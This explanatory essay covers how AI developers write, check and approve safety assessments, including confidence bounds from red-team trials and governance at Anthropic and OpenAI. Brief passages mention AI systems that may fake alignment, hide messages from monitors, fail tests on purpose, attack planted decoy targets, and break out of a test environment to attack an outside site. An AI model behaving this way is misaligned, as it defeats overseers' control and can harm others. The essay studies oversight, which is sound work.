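# How legal, policy and technical staff jointly build AI safety assessments

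## What an AI safety assessment is and what makes one accurate

An AI safety assessment is a document in which a developer or a reviewer judges the risks of an AI model or of its use. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, publish assessments when they release a model and at intervals between releases. These mostly cover severe risks: help with chemical or biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and models that act against the wishes of the people running them. Assessments can be very long. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading guide to the report of that name, gives the report's length as 186 pages.

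To produce an assessment, engineers and scientists test the model, policy staff compare the results with what the company has promised, and lawyers decide what the company can publish. These groups trained in different fields and worry about different mistakes. People disagree about how closely the groups should work together, but any arrangement should be judged by whether the published assessment matches how the model behaves.

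### The documents

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing the model's tests, results and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September, the same day as the model. Customers, researchers, journalists and regulators read system cards to decide whether to use the model and whether to believe the company. They read them too late to influence the release, but the company uses the same test results beforehand to help decide whether to release the model.

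A risk report is a developer's written judgement of the overall risk from its models, often with a private and a public version. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company publishes one every three to six months, covering every model it offers to the public and some it uses only internally. The chief executive and the official in charge of the policy read the report before they decide whether the analysis is adequate and whether development and deployment plans can go ahead. The board, many employees and sometimes outside reviewers also read it. The company removes some passages from the version it releases to the public.

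Safety cases come from older industries such as nuclear power and aviation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines one, in essence, as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A developer writes it before a "go/no go" decision, someone else reviews it, and a board or regulator decides. The developer bears the burden of proof, so the system is considered unsafe until the developer has made a convincing argument that it is safe.

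A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them; it is not an assessment of any particular model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. Staff read the framework to learn what they must test. Regulators read it too, because laws in California, New York and the European Union build on such frameworks, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes. In May 2026, OpenAI added a second framework to explain how its practices line up with those laws (OpenAI, 2026).

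Buhl and colleagues point out that a model can stay below every threshold in a developer's safety framework and still be dangerous if the developer set the thresholds in the wrong place. A safety case therefore has to defend the framework as well as show that the developer followed it.

### Three groups of staff and what they fear

Technical staff design the tests, run them and read the logs. Much of their skill goes into elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance through better prompts, tools or repeated tries. They typically worry about missing something the model can do. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) listed on its policy page cases where it had fallen short of its own rules. In one case, some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answers or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic thought the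 risk of having seriously underestimated the model was low. Engineers also worry about simple mistakes. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a health benchmark 19 days after release because someone had misconfigured the test, and Anthropic had to remove a quotation from its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview because a different model had produced it.

Policy staff connect results to commitments. They ask whether the model has reached a threshold and what the company promised to do if it has. They fear breaking a promise, or wording one so loosely that nobody can tell whether it was kept. Anthropic's list includes both problems. The company finished one round of tests three days late, and it changed a set of test tasks without first updating its policy, which could be read as requiring an update. In April 2026 it clarified a threshold about AI doubling the pace of progress, because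 readers could take the wording to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is a much lower bar. These questions have become harder to answer as models have become stronger. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Legal staff work out what the company must disclose, what it may not disclose, and which sentences it could later have to defend. They worry about public statements that turn out to be false and about true ones that break a contract or an export rule. Anthropic's policy lists contracts and export controls among its grounds for redaction, along with trade secrets, privacy and public safety. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's legal function also decides which updates the document needs and oversees them.

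All of these fears are reasonable. They pull the same sentence in different directions, which is easiest to see by following one.

### One claim, from test to published sentence

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model can take over a well-defended computer network from start to finish. The engineers decide in advance to run 60 attempts. They give the model tools and a time limit, and turn off the filters that would apply to customers. They score each attempt, and the model fails all 60.

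If the model's true success rate is *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^60. At a success rate of 1% that chance is about 55%, so a clean sheet would be no surprise. The chance shrinks as *p* grows. The usual convention is to stop at the value of *p* where it has fallen to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

This is the one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate, about 4.9%. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying the reliability of trained software agents, gives the general formula, 1 − δ^(1/*N*), for *N* trials without an event and an accepted error of δ. The "95%" means that a tester who always computes the bound this way, with the number of attempts fixed in advance, will get a figure at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time.

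To see what 4.9% means in use, multiply. The expected number of events is the probability per query times the number of queries, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) sets out. Over 10,000 tries, then, the result leaves room for up to about 490 successes. Nobody should expect 490, and the true number may well be zero. Sixty attempts just cannot tell these possibilities apart, and the number of attempts needed to do so climbs quickly:

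| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on success rate | Successes this allows in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | about 2,590 |
| 60 | 4.9% | about 490 |
| 299 | 1.0% | about 100 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | about 10 |

Even these figures hold only if the engineers counted the right unit. If the 60 attempts were six prompts run ten times each, they carry less information than 60 different prompts would. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), on an unrelated kind of evaluation, reports that the same results, with no events, give an upper limit of 13.9% when counted as 0 in 20 components and 5.4% when counted as 0 in 54. Engineers also lose the 95% guarantee if they check the bound after every attempt and stop once they like it. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure that keeps its guarantee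 under repeated checks, for the related problem of estimating how likely a not-yet-seen type of failure still is.

A red-team test in which no attack succeeds is evidence of a lower success rate, and more trials make that evidence stronger. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines how far such a result should move a reader who is undecided between two success rates, one twice the other. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, halving the odds on the higher rate takes 138 trials without a success, while 60 such trials lower those odds by only about a quarter. The method is less useful for rare events. If the higher rate is below roughly 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 trials without a success cannot halve the odds. Kaur concludes that developers can work out what a test will entitle them to claim before they run it.

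The engineers write the result as "It failed 60 of 60 attempts under these conditions" and list the conditions. A policy analyst, who needs a yes or no for the framework, shortens this to "The model cannot do this." A lawyer notices that one counterexample would make that statement false and proposes "We found no evidence that it can."

The evidence supports the engineers' sentence. "Cannot" covers every prompt, tool, budget and user, which is far more than 60 attempts with one setup can establish. OpenAI's governance framework rightly treats a one-time attempt to elicit a capability as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use. "We found no evidence" is true, but it would also have been true after six attempts or none, so a reader can't learn from it how thorough the testing was.

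The engineers' sentence also doesn't answer the policy analyst's question of whether the model has reached the threshold. That is a judgement, and the 60 failures are one input to it. An honest document would report the count, the conditions and the 4.9%, and then give the judgement separately, with reasons.

Developers sometimes write this way. In one test, OpenAI planted decoy targets in the computing setup around very hard hacking problems to see whether a model that was stuck would attack them. The earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack 55.4% of the time, while the newer model, Astra, never did. OpenAI added that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real-world settings, because the test covered two planted services in unusually difficult challenges.

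### Five checks of accuracy

An assessment is accurate to the extent that it passes five checks:

1. The test measures the stated capability.
2. The test conditions match real use.
3. The wording is no stronger than the evidence.
4. The public text agrees with the private evidence.
5. Later events bear the judgement out.

A test can fail to measure the intended capability because it measures something else, as when a quiz about network security stands in for breaking into a network. It can also fail because the model has learned to pass it. Kaur therefore sets a separate condition for any inference from tests, which is that a pass should be evidence of an underlying property of the model. More data of the same kind will not provide that evidence. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a related doubt. It argues that Astra may only be pretending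 to share its developer's aims, and that it could pass many of the tests OpenAI published even without pretending.

Assessors have the most latitude in choosing test conditions. Kaur argues that a success rate depends on how testers elicit and score the behaviour, as well as on the model. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that several different scores can all count as accurate, depending on how the company ran the test. "Real use" can also mean more than one set of conditions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model released with two levels of safeguards, and a refusal rate measured on one form is weak evidence about the other. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, warns that developers who test only with safeguards on make a model look less dangerous than it would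 be once someone bypasses them. The number of attempts matters too, since a person who succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries.

Overstatement is often a matter of a few words. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected a passage to make clear that its staff had attacked one key component of a monitoring system, not the whole system. A less clear-cut case is OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra. OpenAI reported having seen no evidence of hidden messages in the model's written reasoning, and took this as a sign that the risk of Astra evading its monitors "may largely be bounded" to tasks needing less reasoning. The word "may" softens the claim, but OpenAI still inferred a limit on the risk from not having seen something, as in the invented example, and here the overview gives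 no count of attempts.

Outsiders usually cannot compare the public text with the private evidence, but some reviewers can. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, drew on a version of Anthropic's report with five passages that the public version lacks.

Later events are the most convincing check and the slowest. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's highest threshold for hacking ability. Four weeks later it concluded that Astra had, so the cautious wording held up. Anthropic, by contrast, revised a past risk rating after finding an eleven-month gap in a safety filter. This check needs care when the events are rare. One successful takeover of a network would refute "the model cannot do this" but not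 an upper bound of 4.9% on the model's success rate. Six months without a takeover would be weak evidence for either claim.

Good writing doesn't help an assessment pass any of these checks, because each one compares the document with something outside it. The network test would fail all five even if an excellent editor wrote it up with clear tables and a correctly computed bound. In this example, the test was a multiple-choice quiz. The engineers ran it with the customer filters on, though the threat was a thief who would run the model without them. The summary uses the word "cannot". An internal memo records two partial successes that the scoring rule counted as failures, and a month after release somebody uses the model to break into a network. A reader who had only the document could have caught perhaps one of these failures, the word "cannot". Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that critics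 of safety cases in older industries have made a similar complaint for years. The critics argue that a well-made argument can give false assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to produce and just as hard to review.

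## Who writes, checks and approves assessments at the leading AI developers

The engineer, the policy analyst and the lawyer in the network example each wanted a different sentence. Someone has to choose the wording and decide what to do about the model, though not necessarily the same person. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules for this, and at both companies the chief executive or someone very close to that level makes the final decision before a release. The rules differ more in how they handle objections before they reach that level. Neither company has published much about what its lawyers and policy staff do.

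### How a risk report moves through Anthropic

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's own subject matter experts assess the risks and draft the risk report. Anthropic doesn't name their teams. Having the same people do both should make the wording more accurate, since someone who knows how the 60 attempts went is less likely to write that the model "cannot" do the task. But they may also be slow to notice flaws in their own reasoning.

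Anthropic asks other staff to comment on the draft, especially on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence. It usually asks trusted outsiders too. The authors may revise the draft in response, but they don't have to. The comments matter mostly because Anthropic sends them with the report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy. After both approve the report, Anthropic also sends the staff comments to the board. If a colleague objects to a word such as "cannot" and the authors keep it, the executives and the board should still see the objection. Anthropic doesn't specify whether they see it in full or in summary, or whether anyone has to answer it.

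The Responsible Scaling Officer has a lot of power over this process. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over the post from fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish in October 2024. The officer approves decisions to develop or release models, interprets the policy in doubtful cases, checks major contracts against it, and makes sure the work has enough resources. The officer and the chief executive propose policy changes for the board to approve. So one person helps to write the thresholds, judges whether a model has crossed them, and approves the report of that judgement.

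The threshold for automated AI research shows why this matters. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, clarified this threshold in April and revised it again in July. In July, it decided that a model does not cross the threshold if AI progress as a whole is steady, even if that progress would have been much slower without AI's help. It reasoned that steady progress gives no strong reason to expect a runaway acceleration. That may be right, but the decision also affects when Anthropic must get an outside review. A review is required if a model crosses this threshold and the public report leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. The officer is among those who can make that finding about the report.

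Anthropic staff who think the company has broken its policy can report it anonymously. They can send the report to someone other than the officer, including at least one executive the officer doesn't manage, and can take a complaint about the officer to a board member. The board gets an update on these reports every quarter. About once a year, Anthropic pays an outside firm to check whether it followed its main procedures. The review covers only procedure, so the firm could find that Anthropic followed every step even if its judgement of the risk was badly wrong.

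### What reaches Anthropic's board

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust ordinarily hear about a risk report after the chief executive and the officer have approved it. Anthropic describes the Trust as an independent body whose members have no financial stake in the company. The Trust helps elect the board, and directors it appointed now form a majority.

The exception is that the board and the Trust must both approve the report themselves when marginal risk analysis plays a major part in a decision to go ahead. This is Anthropic's term for analysis in which a company may argue that its model adds little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. It seems sensible to require their approval here, because the argument is tempting for a company in a race, whose own model looks better next to those of careless competitors. Anthropic must also explain in the report how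 its models and protections compare with those of competitors, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

In April 2026 the Trust gained further powers to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers at about the time it goes to the board, and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The chief executive and the officer will normally have made their decision by then. Anthropic hopes to move the review to before the board reads the report, and may later require this.

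Anthropic's directors judge what the experts found, but they don't choose the tests. In 2024 the company decided against having directors approve tests in advance, because the most accurate tests changed too often. The directors depend on the experts to have tested for the right things.

Ordinary employees are a further check, though a narrower one than before. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy was to show the complete report to all staff with regular clearance. Now at least 200 employees must see it, and the rest get a version with a few passages removed. Anthropic said it made the change because the company was growing and some facts were both important to the risk judgement and too sensitive to share widely. It still relies on employees who read the full text to object if the public version hides too much. The number of these readers matters because few outsiders can compare the two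 versions.

Anthropic's policy sets out these steps for risk reports but has no equivalent procedure for system cards or for the shorter analyses the company publishes when a new model is much more capable than those it has already assessed. The officer must still approve the release decision, but the policy does not specify who drafts those documents or who may challenge them.

### OpenAI's two reports and its advisory group

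OpenAI divides its assessment into two reports. The Capabilities Report describes what the model can do. It includes the results of automated tests and anything that should change how a reader interprets them. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that would suggest the model has reached a dangerous level of capability. The Safeguards Report describes how harm could occur, which protections apply, how well they work, what risk remains, and what is still uncertain.

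Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI describes as a cross-functional group of its leaders. After reading the Capabilities Report, the group can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive", which can include attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or tests by an outside organisation. In the network example, someone ought to notice at this stage that the test was a multiple-choice quiz. The report should also include the two partial successes from the internal memo, because they affect how to read a score of 0 out of 60.

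After reading the Safeguards Report, the group can recommend release or ask for more evidence that the protections work. If it finds the protections too weak, it can suggest stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI asks the group to keep its requests as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk.

The group only advises. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the decision and can do so without the group. In OpenAI's words, the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". OpenAI's leadership also appoints the members, who serve for a year at a time, and the chair, who makes the group's final decisions. Leadership could decline to reappoint a member who objects too often. There is no public record of this happening, but the rules don't prevent it.

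The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. OpenAI states that power openly, whereas in ordinary cases Anthropic promises only to inform its board. Anthropic gives its staff more access than OpenAI does. OpenAI employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive material. They can also report breaches of the framework through a dedicated channel, but the framework doesn't include a round of staff comments on each report.

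Anthropic and OpenAI also handle the argument from competitors' models differently. Anthropic asks its directors to take responsibility for the argument. OpenAI allows itself to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protections. It must first judge that this won't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and keep its protections stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI doesn't require approval beyond the usual decision-makers, and it relies more than Anthropic on the public finding out.

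### Who decided about Astra

OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how such a judgement develops, though not who makes it. In August, OpenAI warned that the model's hacking ability might have reached Critical, the highest level. It based the warning on a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments, and published it the day after reaching that conclusion.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the further testing. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than the previous model and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it broke through both. These results led to the Critical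 rating on 1 September. Doubting a result and designing a better test, as the testers did here, would also have caught the problem with the quiz.

In the same post, OpenAI also judged Astra's protections good enough for release. This second judgement is harder to check. The April 2025 framework gives detailed examples of protections for High, the level below Critical. For Critical, OpenAI wrote that it would halt further development until it had specified the protections needed, and that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), on 18 August 2026, OpenAI was still promising a revision. Two weeks later it judged the protections sufficient "under our Preparedness Framework". It described the protections but had published no standard for judging whether they were sufficient.

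Neither post mentions the Safety Advisory Group, and OpenAI writes "we" throughout. The group may well have reviewed everything as the framework requires, but readers of these posts can't tell whether it agreed, objected or asked for more time.

Some decisions can't wait for a report. OpenAI tightened its monitoring after its models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. If the monitors now detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The burden of proof is on whoever wants to continue, as it is in a safety case. OpenAI doesn't list policy or legal staff among the people paged, which makes sense given the time limit.

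### Where OpenAI's testers sit

The first version of OpenAI's framework, from 2023, assigned the testing and the regular reports to a Preparedness team. That team was to consult others, including Policy Research, when it collected recommendations. OpenAI (2025) still described the Preparedness team in similar terms in an update for the Paris AI summit, but the framework that followed two months later does not assign the reports to any particular team.

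Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported in July that OpenAI was merging safety and research under a new vice president and that its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. According to 24matins' *Un départ stratégique secoue l'équipe sécurité d'OpenAI* (2026), the merger was meant to bring safety work into model development earlier.

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, which OpenAI denied. The dispute is partly about wording. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) explains in a correction that nobody disputes that separate senior staff now lead the work on different risks. OpenAI says that its leads for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety.

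There is a decent argument for spreading the work across teams. People can file warnings with a central risk team and then forget them, and its members may not know the models as well as the engineers who build them. The Next Web presents this case fairly but raises two concerns: no single team now sees the whole picture, and the people who decide sit inside the teams shipping the product. The first concern seems weaker if all the leads report to one person, and the second depends on who that person reports to. Since the July merger, the testers probably report to the chief executive through someone who is also responsible for research and would be hurt by any delay.

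The published rules don't yet reflect these changes. In May 2026 OpenAI listed a Head of Preparedness among the people who could propose changes to its governance framework. By August Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness, had moved to work on self-improving AI.

### Where policy and legal staff come in

Anthropic gives neither policy staff nor lawyers a named role in drafting or approving a risk report, but some of the contents would be hard to produce without them. Whenever Anthropic relies on marginal risk, it owes readers an account of its dealings with policymakers, which has to come from the people who deal with them. Lawyers presumably help decide when export rules or a contract require the company to remove a passage. Anthropic may withhold material even from its outside reviewers if sharing it would endanger the company's legal right to treat it as confidential, and an engineer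 can't make that judgement alone. The policy doesn't specify whether lawyers only mark the passage or also rewrite the sentences around it.

OpenAI discloses a little more. Its governance framework provides for "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" to make sure the people managing risk follow it. The general counsel and the chief compliance officer can propose changes to the framework, and the legal function helps determine when the company should reassess it. These roles concern the rules and the process. OpenAI names no lawyer who reviews a particular report and doesn't say whether a lawyer may change the technical wording.

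Anthropic and OpenAI both keep their legal duties in separate documents from their own safety policies. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and addresses the definitions in laws such as California's elsewhere. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company's governance framework also covers single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion and killed nobody would meet only the governance framework's definition.

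The separation lets engineers improve a test without waiting for a change in the law. It also requires someone to judge the same evidence under two definitions and keep the answers consistent. Policy staff working with lawyers are well suited to this job, but neither company has publicly assigned it to anyone.

### What the European code adds

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary code that helps companies show they comply with the EU AI Act. To follow its safety chapter, OpenAI records its assessment of a model in a Safety and Security Model Report and publishes details in the system card or elsewhere. The company also writes down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning. In the network example, staff might write that their judgement no longer holds if anyone gets the model to succeed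 with a new tool, so that readers would know what to watch for after release.

OpenAI must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to think that the case for accepting the risk has seriously weakened. This could happen if more training changes the model's abilities or a serious incident occurs. For its most capable models, the company also checks every six months whether an update is due. It can skip the update if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. A company that releases models frequently could use the second exception repeatedly.

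The Code also affects who is responsible. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary provides the company's most capable models in the EU and is responsible for complying with the Code. The subsidiary's board oversees the risk for European purposes, so a second board oversees models that the chief executive in the United States has approved. OpenAI doesn't explain what would happen if the subsidiary's directors disagreed with the chief executive's decision.

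A sample framework by METR (2025), modelled on the Code, has headings for qualified evaluation teams, adequate resources for them, and independent external assessors. Its section on responsibility for risk covers the definition of responsibilities, resource allocation and a healthy risk culture. OpenAI's public framework has less detail about staff. It names the companies and boards that bear responsibility, but doesn't give the size, qualifications or budget of the teams that run the tests. OpenAI calls the document a summary, so the full version may include these details. Outside help is optional under the public framework, which states that OpenAI "may" ask independent experts to test a model or its protections.

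The table sets out what each company has published about its main internal assessments.

| Step | Anthropic: risk reports | OpenAI: Capabilities and Safeguards Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Internal subject matter experts; teams not named | Authors not named in the current framework |
| Challenge | Comments from staff and usually from trusted outsiders, sent up with the report | Safety Advisory Group, which can ask for more tests or outside opinions |
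| Approval | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a person the chief executive names |
| Board | Informed after approval; must approve, with the Trust, if marginal risk plays a major part | A committee can review decisions; the board can reverse them |
| Policy staff | No named role | No named role in the current framework |
| Legal review | No named role; legal duties are a ground for removing passages | Reviews of whether the process follows the governance framework; none described for individual reports |

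## The view that a shared document lets separate specialists work together

Anthropic and OpenAI have published who approves an assessment, but very little about how engineers, policy staff and lawyers come to agree on its wording. Some historians and sociologists of science would say that the three groups don't need to agree on much, because people with different training can cooperate through a shared object, such as a map, a machine or a document, that each group uses in its own way. If that is right, a company can let its specialists keep to their own fields and focus on designing a good document.

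### Physicists and engineers in the radar lab

Peter Galison, a historian of science, developed the idea of a trading zone in his 1997 book *Image and Logic*. A trading zone is a setting where groups with different methods and vocabularies cooperate without agreeing on what their work means. Galison wanted to explain how theorists, experimenters and instrument makers in physics work together, although they read different journals, go to different conferences and often disagree about what exists. He drew on anthropologists' studies of peoples who trade without sharing a culture. In *Trading with the Enemy* (2010), he gives the example of two people who swap a salt shaker for a statuette. One may worship the statuette while the other just likes the look of it, but they only have to agree on the swap.

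Galison's best-known example is the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which opened in late 1940 to build radar sets around a new British source of microwaves. *Trading Zone*, an excerpt from his book, describes the laboratory's first room. The staff divided it by radar component, so two physicists shared a corner with an engineer who had recorded sound for a film studio.

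The engineers soon needed help from theorists. Microwaves are about as long as the parts of an ordinary circuit, so their energy leaks away and the usual circuit formulas fail. Julian Schwinger, a theoretical physicist, could start from the basic equations of electricity and magnetism, but nobody could design equipment by solving them again for every pipe and cavity. He gradually adopted an engineering method called the equivalent circuit, which represents something complicated, such as a loudspeaker, as a simple circuit that gives the same output for the same input. Schwinger's group did this for microwave equipment. Physicists could treat the resulting diagram as shorthand for a difficult calculation and engineers could treat it as another component, so both could use it to build radar.

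Galison compares what happened to the way languages form at a border. People start with a jargon, a few terms for a narrow task. If they keep trading, they may develop a pidgin, a simplified language built from parts of at least two others. A pidgin becomes a creole when it is rich enough for children to grow up speaking it. Equivalent circuits began as a jargon that joined pieces of physics to pieces of circuit design. The laboratory's staff taught the new methods in seminars and then in courses. Galison says the pidgin had become a creole after the war, when students could train in microwave electronics without belonging to either of the older fields.

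The people who write AI assessments have probably developed a pidgin. Engineers, policy staff and lawyers all use words such as "threshold", "safeguard" and "elicitation", though few of them could do each other's jobs. Galison suggests, in what he calls speculation, that a pidgin may last longer when three or more groups share it, as these three do, because no single group can easily absorb it back into its own language.

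One detail of the radar story suggests that a document may not be enough. A physicist at the laboratory complained that seminars left out too much and that written reports were "either too detailed or simply unread", and he wanted people to work in the same group. A document that colleagues revise together may avoid some of these problems. *Life in the Trading Zone*, a study of an interactive marketing company, found that staff from different communities coordinated by making their work visible and legible to each other and by revising it as they went. A 186-page report that arrives at the end is closer to the written reports the physicist complained about.

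### Specimens in a museum

The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer focused on the shared objects themselves in their 1989 study of the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley. *Boundary Objects* describes how the museum depended on its director, a wealthy patron, university administrators, amateur collectors and trappers. The director wanted to advance the theory of evolution. Some of the people who supplied animals cared about conservation, and others hoped to make money.

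Star and Griesemer concluded that these people could cooperate because the museum set standard methods for its suppliers and because everyone worked with shared items, such as specimens, field notes and maps, which Star and Griesemer called boundary objects. Each group uses a boundary object in its own way, but all recognise it as the same thing. A trapper with no interest in evolutionary biology could sell a specimen that the director then used as data, provided the trapper had followed the museum's methods.

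Later writers have mostly remembered the flexibility. In *This is Not a Boundary Object* (2010), Star objects that this was only one of three parts of the idea. The object also has to suit how the groups organise their work and information, and people have to move back and forth between a loose shared version and the more exact versions each group needs. In an AI company, the loose version might be the summary of a risk report. The engineers also need their logs, the policy staff need a table of results against thresholds, and the lawyers need a record of which documents support which sentences. If staff can't reliably get from the summary to these more exact versions, the company has reproduced only the easiest part of the museum's system.

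Gorman, Calleja-López and colleagues (2013), in *Integrating Ethicists and Social Scientists into Cutting Edge Research and Technological Development*, connect the museum with the radar lab by treating the emerging radar system as a boundary object, because each kind of expert pictured it differently. They suggest that working prototypes and detailed plans can partly substitute for a creole, a language the groups develop in common. The groups may therefore need less common language if they have a good enough shared object to refer to.

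### Free or forced, separate or merged

Cooperation at a company isn't entirely voluntary. A lawyer who can delete a sentence from a shared document is in a different position from a trapper who can sell his animals elsewhere. Harry Collins, Robert Evans and Michael Gorman allowed for this in 2007 when they classified trading zones by whether the groups cooperate freely or under coercion, and by whether they stay distinct or merge into one culture.

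| | Groups stay distinct | Groups merge |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation is free** | Fractionated: the groups share an object, or rely on people who can talk to both sides | Inter-language: the groups develop a common language and perhaps a new field, such as biochemistry |
| **Cooperation is coerced** | Enforced: one group makes another work on its terms | Subversive: one group's language and methods displace the other's |

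A safety assessment team belongs mainly in the fractionated box, because the three groups keep their own expertise and work together through a shared draft. Some staff may also have interactional expertise, meaning that they can discuss a field as its members do without being able to do its work. But Collins, Evans and Gorman observed that one kind of zone can sit inside another, and a collaboration can move from box to box. For example, if a lawyer strikes out "It failed 60 of 60 attempts" and the engineers can't restore it, cooperation over that sentence is enforced.

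Engineers may then start writing "We found no evidence that it can" in their own notes before any lawyer asks them to. That would be a move into the subversive box, and it seems worse than an open veto, because after a veto the count of 60 still exists in an earlier draft, where a reviewer might find it. Once the engineers have adopted the lawyers' habits, perhaps nobody will write the count down in a form that others can use.

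Galison doubts that influence between unequal groups runs only one way. The physicists had more prestige than the radio engineers and controlled the radar programme, yet the engineers' habit of ignoring everything between input and output later shaped Schwinger's most abstract work. He suspects that the stronger group often supplies the words of a shared language and the weaker group the grammar. If AI companies follow this pattern, policy staff and lawyers would supply terms such as "catastrophic" and "unacceptable", while the engineers would supply the rules for counting, which an outside reader who recognised the terms could easily miss.

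### A small safety case

A safety case is a promising boundary object because it is more structured than a specimen or a summary. Safety cases became a formal part of British nuclear regulation in 1965. Buhl and colleagues explain that other industries followed after a series of accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s, when critics argued that companies were following design rules without considering how their own systems might fail. By 2025, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had written safety cases into their frameworks, and outside reviewers have since examined one from Google DeepMind.

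The writer of a safety case starts with a top claim, the statement that the decision-maker needs to be true, and breaks it into smaller claims that are easier to check. In the argument, the writer explains why the top claim follows if the smaller claims hold. Evidence, such as a test log or an expert's report, supports the lowest-level claims. The writer also states the scope, the conditions under which the case applies. A defeater is a specific doubt about the evidence, a claim, or the argument that, if true, would make that part of the case fail.

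Suppose the company in the network example wants to release its model after the 60 failures, which occurred with the customer filters off. Someone writes this top claim: "Releasing the model does not create an unacceptable risk that someone will use it to take over a well-defended network." The claim covers the current version of the model, offered for six months through the company's own service with its filters on. The argument is that the model rarely succeeds in tests, attackers will face similar conditions, and the remaining success rate is low enough to accept.

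| Supporting claim | Evidence | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The model succeeds in fewer than 5% of attempts on the test networks | 60 failures in 60 planned attempts, which give a 95% upper bound of 4.9% | The engineers used six prompts ten times each, or the model failed on purpose |
| Real well-defended networks are at least as hard to attack | A comparison by outside security experts | The test networks had no careless employees to trick |
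| Attackers will not have much better tools or more time | A survey of tools now on sale | Someone releases a better tool next month |
| A success rate below 5% is low enough, given the filters and the number of people likely to try | None yet | An attacker can keep trying |

The empty cell is the most useful part of the table. A model with a true success rate of 4.9% would have a slightly better than even chance of getting in at least once in 14 independent tries. The company needs evidence about its filters, monitoring and customers to defend the last claim, and most of that evidence will come from people who weren't involved in the test.

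The gap grows if the company sets itself a strict target. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a yearly chance of one in ten million or more of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Suppose that only one person a year used the model to attack a network, made a single attempt, and had a 4.9% chance of success. The company would still have to show that fewer than about one in 490,000 successful attacks would kill that many people. The engineers could lower the 4.9% by running more test attempts, but they could not learn from those attempts how many people die when a hospital or a power company loses its network.

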